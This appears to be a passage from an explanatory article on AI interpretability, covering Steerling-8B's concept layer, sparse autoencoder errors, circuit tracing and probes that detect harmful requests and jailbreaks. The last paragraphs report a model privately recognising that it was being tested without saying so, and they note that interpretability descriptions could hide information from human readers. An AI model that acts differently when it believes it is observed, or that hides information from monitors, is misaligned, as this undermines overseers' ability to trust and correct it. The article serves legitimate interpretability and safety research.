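Guide Labs designed both Steerling-8B and most of the measures it uses to judge the model, and some of the scores are hard to interpret. For example, the average error in detecting known concepts is 0.002, but a detector that gave every concept the same small probability would have an error of only 0.0027 if a typical passage contained ten of the 33,732 concepts. A better indication is that Steerling-8B's detector ranks cases with a concept above cases without it 96.2% of the time.

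Language models also supplied many of the labels and ratings. In a study with people, the automated names for known concepts scored 3.98 out of 5 for how well they fitted a set of characteristic words, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had suggested. This supports the names as descriptions of words that occur together, but it does not test whether the concept inside Steerling-8B has the same meaning.

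The discovered concepts are harder to check because they had no names during training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) explains that researchers name them afterwards from the tokens they promote most. Some are easy to recognise, such as British spellings or words for "you" in six languages. On a combined score for distinctness and coherence, the discovered concepts centred around 0.20 to 0.30 and the known ones around 0.35 to 0.45, with substantial overlap. A language model rated both groups as similarly clear and useful, but it saw only the tokens and labels. The tokens show what a concept adds to the output, but not what activates it.

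A short LessWrong post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, argues that training on concept labels could make the model look interpretable even if the named concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The design partly addresses this objection, because every active concept adds a known amount to each token's score, and removing that amount while keeping everything else fixed changes the score accordingly. But the model computes its concepts from h, which the transformer has already produced by processing the text. The concept layer contains only about 4% of the model's parameters, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that the rest is understandable.

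The way concepts add to the scores also limits what one concept can explain. A concept's activity can't be negative, so a concept that adds more to the score of "50" than to that of "5" always favours "50". Suppose a doctor asks for the dose of a drug in milligrams, and the right answer is 50 for an adult and 5 for a small child. A concept for drug doses may be highly active in both cases, but it can't be what makes the answer change. Another named concept, such as one for children's medicine, might make the difference, but so might a discovered concept or the residual. Even if the named concept does, the doctor can't see how the transformer computed that concept's activity.

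## What sparse dictionaries leave unexplained in language models

Steerling-8B has a concept layer because its developers built one in before training. In an ordinary language model, researchers have to look for concepts afterwards. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second, much simpler network that rewrites the model's internal state as a sum of a few features. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the sum in essentially this form:

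x = f1·v1 + f2·v2 + … + b + error

Here x is the state at one point in the model, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each v is a fixed list of the same length that represents one feature, each f is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. The full set of features, called a dictionary, can number in the millions, but typically only about a hundred are active at once. Researchers name a feature by examining the text that activates it. The error is the part of x that the features don't reproduce, so the sum is always exact, as it is in Steerling-8B.

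A language model split by a sparse dictionary resembles a hybrid, with the features as the transparent module and the error as the residual. But the model finished training before the dictionary existed, so training cannot have moved computation from one to the other. The dictionary can help show where computation lies in the finished model, but not where training pushed it. The boundary between features and error also depends on the dictionary's size, since a larger dictionary usually leaves a smaller error in the same model.

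Training a sparse dictionary favours common features because learning a rare one barely lowers the average squared error. Boosting similarly corrects large groups first. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites earlier work in which the frequency of concepts such as cities and chemical elements predicted whether dictionaries learned them. Rare concepts are therefore more likely to remain in the dictionary's error, even if they are important.

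### The cost of deleting the error

Researchers measure how much the error matters by deleting it, letting the model continue from the features alone, and checking how much worse its predictions become. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, using a dictionary of 16 million features at a layer near the end of OpenAI's GPT-4.

The dictionary scored 98.2% on the usual measure, which compares the damage from deleting the error with the damage from setting the whole state to zero. But zeroing the state damages the model so badly that even a poor dictionary gets a high score. If zeroing raised the loss by 10 units, for example, a score of 98.2% would still leave an increase of 0.18, which is large for a language model.

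Gao and colleagues therefore expressed the loss as the amount of training compute a model would need to reach it. Deleting the error at a single layer raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with 10% as much compute.

Some of that damage may come from putting the model in an unnatural state, the "spoofing" problem with removal tests. Engels and colleagues review mixed evidence on this. One study found that dictionary errors harmed predictions more than random changes of the same size. In two later studies, the difference disappeared when the random changes followed the direction from one real state to another.

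A larger dictionary would reduce the unexplained variation only up to a point. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts this variation from dictionary size and the number of active features. With 128 active features, the formula predicts that about 23% of the variation would be unexplained with a dictionary of 16 million features, and 18% with an infinitely large one. They suggest that the states may contain other kinds of structure, or noise, that sparse features cannot capture. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

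### What the error consists of

Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error from the state x with a linear formula in three open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. If a dictionary lacks a feature, that feature's contribution ends up in the error. A linear formula can often recover this contribution, but not noise or complicated combinations of features.

The formula explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the dictionary, and typically about half. A separate linear formula explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size. Large dictionaries also performed poorly on mostly the same tokens as small ones, so a developer can use a small dictionary to predict where a large one is likely to fail.

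Shrinkage explains only part of this predictability. If a dictionary made every state x 10% too small, the error would always be 0.1x, which is trivial to predict linearly. The reconstructions were about 10% too small, but the predicted error pointed in a clearly different direction from x.

Larger dictionaries reduced the linear part of the error, as expected if they were learning missing features. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew when the number of active features was fixed. A better method of choosing the active features hardly reduced it either. New dictionaries that Engels and colleagues trained on the two parts left 59% of the nonlinear part and 54% of the linear part unexplained. That difference is too small to show by itself that the two parts differ in kind, but it agrees with the other results.

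Both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so neither is harmless noise. The linear part isn't readable, because the formula that predicts it is a table of millions of unnamed numbers, but a simple detector with access to the full state can still use its information.

### Error nodes in circuits

An average loss doesn't show which computations depend on the error. To find out, researchers trace circuits, which are diagrams of how features influence one another and the output. Marks and colleagues include the errors in these diagrams as separate nodes, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* still did so in 2026.

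Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the athlete that the managers like does". The sparse dictionaries' reconstruction errors made up only 1% to 15% of the variation in the model's states. Yet deleting the errors in the state that passes from layer to layer severely disrupted the model. Deleting a few important features also destroyed its ability to choose the verb, even with every error left in place. Neither the features nor the errors could do the task alone, so assigning each a percentage of the model's performance would have little meaning.

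For sentences with a clause between the subject and the verb, the circuit described in words has 86 nodes. It clearly shows how the model identifies the subject and carries its grammatical number past the clause, but it accounts for only 21% of the model's performance.

In another experiment, the readable features contained almost everything that mattered. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. On balanced data, its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time and the profession only 62%. They then examined the 67 features in the classifier's circuit and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Afterward, its answers matched gender 54% of the time, close to chance, and profession 88.5%.

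They also retrained the edited classifier on the original misleading data. If the errors had contained an easily usable signal of gender, the classifier could have learned to rely on it, but its match with gender fell further, to 52%. So the features that mattered for this decision were the ones people could read and remove. However, gender is very common in biographies, and a dictionary is much more likely to learn it than a rare warning sign.

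*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced components throughout an 18-layer model with transcoders, which predict a component's output instead of reconstructing the model's state. On tokens that the original model predicted correctly but without great confidence, the version with transcoders made the same prediction half the time.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the errors back, which makes the output match exactly. In the resulting diagram, an error node influences other nodes but has no inputs, so nobody can trace where its contribution came from. They measure what the diagrams explain in two ways:

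| Type of transcoder | Important inputs explained | Influence traced back to the prompt | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per layer | 78% | 37% | 3.7 steps |
| Cross-layer | 80% | 61% | 2.3 steps |

A cross-layer transcoder lets one feature contribute to several later layers, which shortens the paths. The two types of transcoder explain almost the same share of each node's inputs, but the unexplained share compounds along a path. For the cross-layer type, losing 20% at each of 2.3 steps leaves 0.8^2.3, or about 60%. For the other type, losing 22% at each of 3.7 steps leaves about 40%. Both results are close to the measured figures. A computation with many steps is therefore harder to trace than one with few steps, even if the dictionary describes each step equally well.

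The diagrams also take as given which earlier words the model attends to, and the error nodes do not represent the computation that determines this. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the diagram showed that it had copied the letter next to the right date, but not how it had identified the date.

In one example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to write malware that searches for passwords, even though the user had scrambled the spelling to hide the request. The diagram contained readable features related to refusal, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace how the model had recognised the request as harmful.

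They point out that the prompt was very different from typical ones, so the transcoder probably described it badly. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports more generally that unfamiliar inputs often have larger reconstruction errors, and that adding typing mistakes to text activated spurious features in GPT-2. The way the model recognises harmful requests may thus be no more opaque than its other computations. But people trying to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual prompts, so the error may be largest where an auditor most needs an explanation.

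### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse features preserve the information needed to recognise harmful requests (*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*, 2025). They trained linear probes on a 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2 to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. These probes are simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers.

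The harmful requests included jailbreaks, which wrap a request in text meant to get past a model's safeguards. Some harmless examples were requests to count the words in harmful text. For the unfamiliar test, the team used other collections of requests, new jailbreaks, and new harmless instructions, such as repeating the text in capitals.

The table shows approximately how often each probe gave a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one:

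| What the probe receives | Training data | New data of the same kind | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full state | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Features only, original dictionary | 99.9% | 99.8% | 95% |
| Features only, dictionary adapted to chat | 99.9% | 99.8% | 96% |

Deleting the error had little effect on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data it raised the share of pairs in the wrong order from at most about one in a thousand to about one in twenty. A developer who tested only on familiar requests would have concluded that the features contained everything necessary.

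Probes limited to a few features did worse. A probe with a single feature could not separate even the training data. Probes with about 20 features were adequate on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite because they thought a probe with only a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

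The most direct explanation for the table is that the error contained information about harmful intent. Both kinds of probe received equally long lists of numbers, so the gap can't be due to limiting the number of features in a probe. But the information may also have remained after the error was removed, in a form that the probe did not learn to use. Each probe separated the training data almost perfectly, and several patterns could have achieved that. Without the error, the probe may have relied more on patterns that failed on new requests. Training a new probe on the unfamiliar requests, again without the error, would help settle this. If it performed almost perfectly, the information must still have been there.

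The dictionary may also have described the unfamiliar requests poorly. Adapting it to chat data closed about a fifth of the gap, so the choice of training text explains some of the loss. For the probes with few features, Smith and colleagues suggest that "harmful intent" may mix many concepts, or that the dictionary may have missed some relevant ones. They suspect several causes contributed.

Even if the information was in the error, the experiment does not show that the model used it, because a probe can detect information that has no effect on whether the model refuses. The same removal test as for Steerling-8B's residual could check this by deleting the error during harmful requests. Since any large disturbance might prevent a refusal, the result could be compared with the effect of deleting an equally large but irrelevant part of the state.

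*Rakuten SAE probes for PII detection*, a report by the interpretability company Goodfire on detecting personal information, argues that most tests of sparse features use clean labels and familiar data, and so may underestimate how useful the features are in practice. This is a fair criticism of many comparisons, but in the harmful-intent test, the features did worst on the unfamiliar data. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* also reports that probes on sparse features did not consistently beat simpler methods under difficult conditions. It adds that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks, so a dictionary with a smaller error may not keep more of the information those tasks need.

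### Dictionaries since 2025

The 10% figure for GPT-4 and the measurements of Engels and colleagues date from 2024 and describe models now several generations old. Dictionaries have improved since then. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) provide dictionaries for every layer of Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They trained a few partly to preserve the language model's predictions, which should reduce the errors that most affect the output, even small ones.

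Some of their transcoders also include a linear shortcut from input to output. The shortcut can reduce the measured error, but it is a large table of numbers without named features, much like an unnamed side channel. A smaller error therefore doesn't always mean that people can read more of the computation.

The largest interpretability teams have scaled back their goal of explaining everything in a model. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the Google DeepMind team reports that it has moved from reverse-engineering models to solving practical safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, which had long aimed to break models down completely into readable parts. Researchers still use sparse autoencoders, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe a new version that averages over whole turns of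 a conversation.

Some researchers now question whether interpreting a network requires a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can understand most of a network's neurons directly, and that sparse autoencoders study an approximation instead of the network itself. If so, much of the error may come from the approximation rather than from an opaque part of the network. People found neurons much harder to interpret than sparse features in Pythia-70M, but that model is tiny by current standards.

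Another method replaces the dictionary with ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one language model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this, and other methods supported this finding. However, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than faithful explanation, a description could encode information in its choice of words that a human reader would miss, just as the exact value of a concept score, such as 0.73, can identify a cat.
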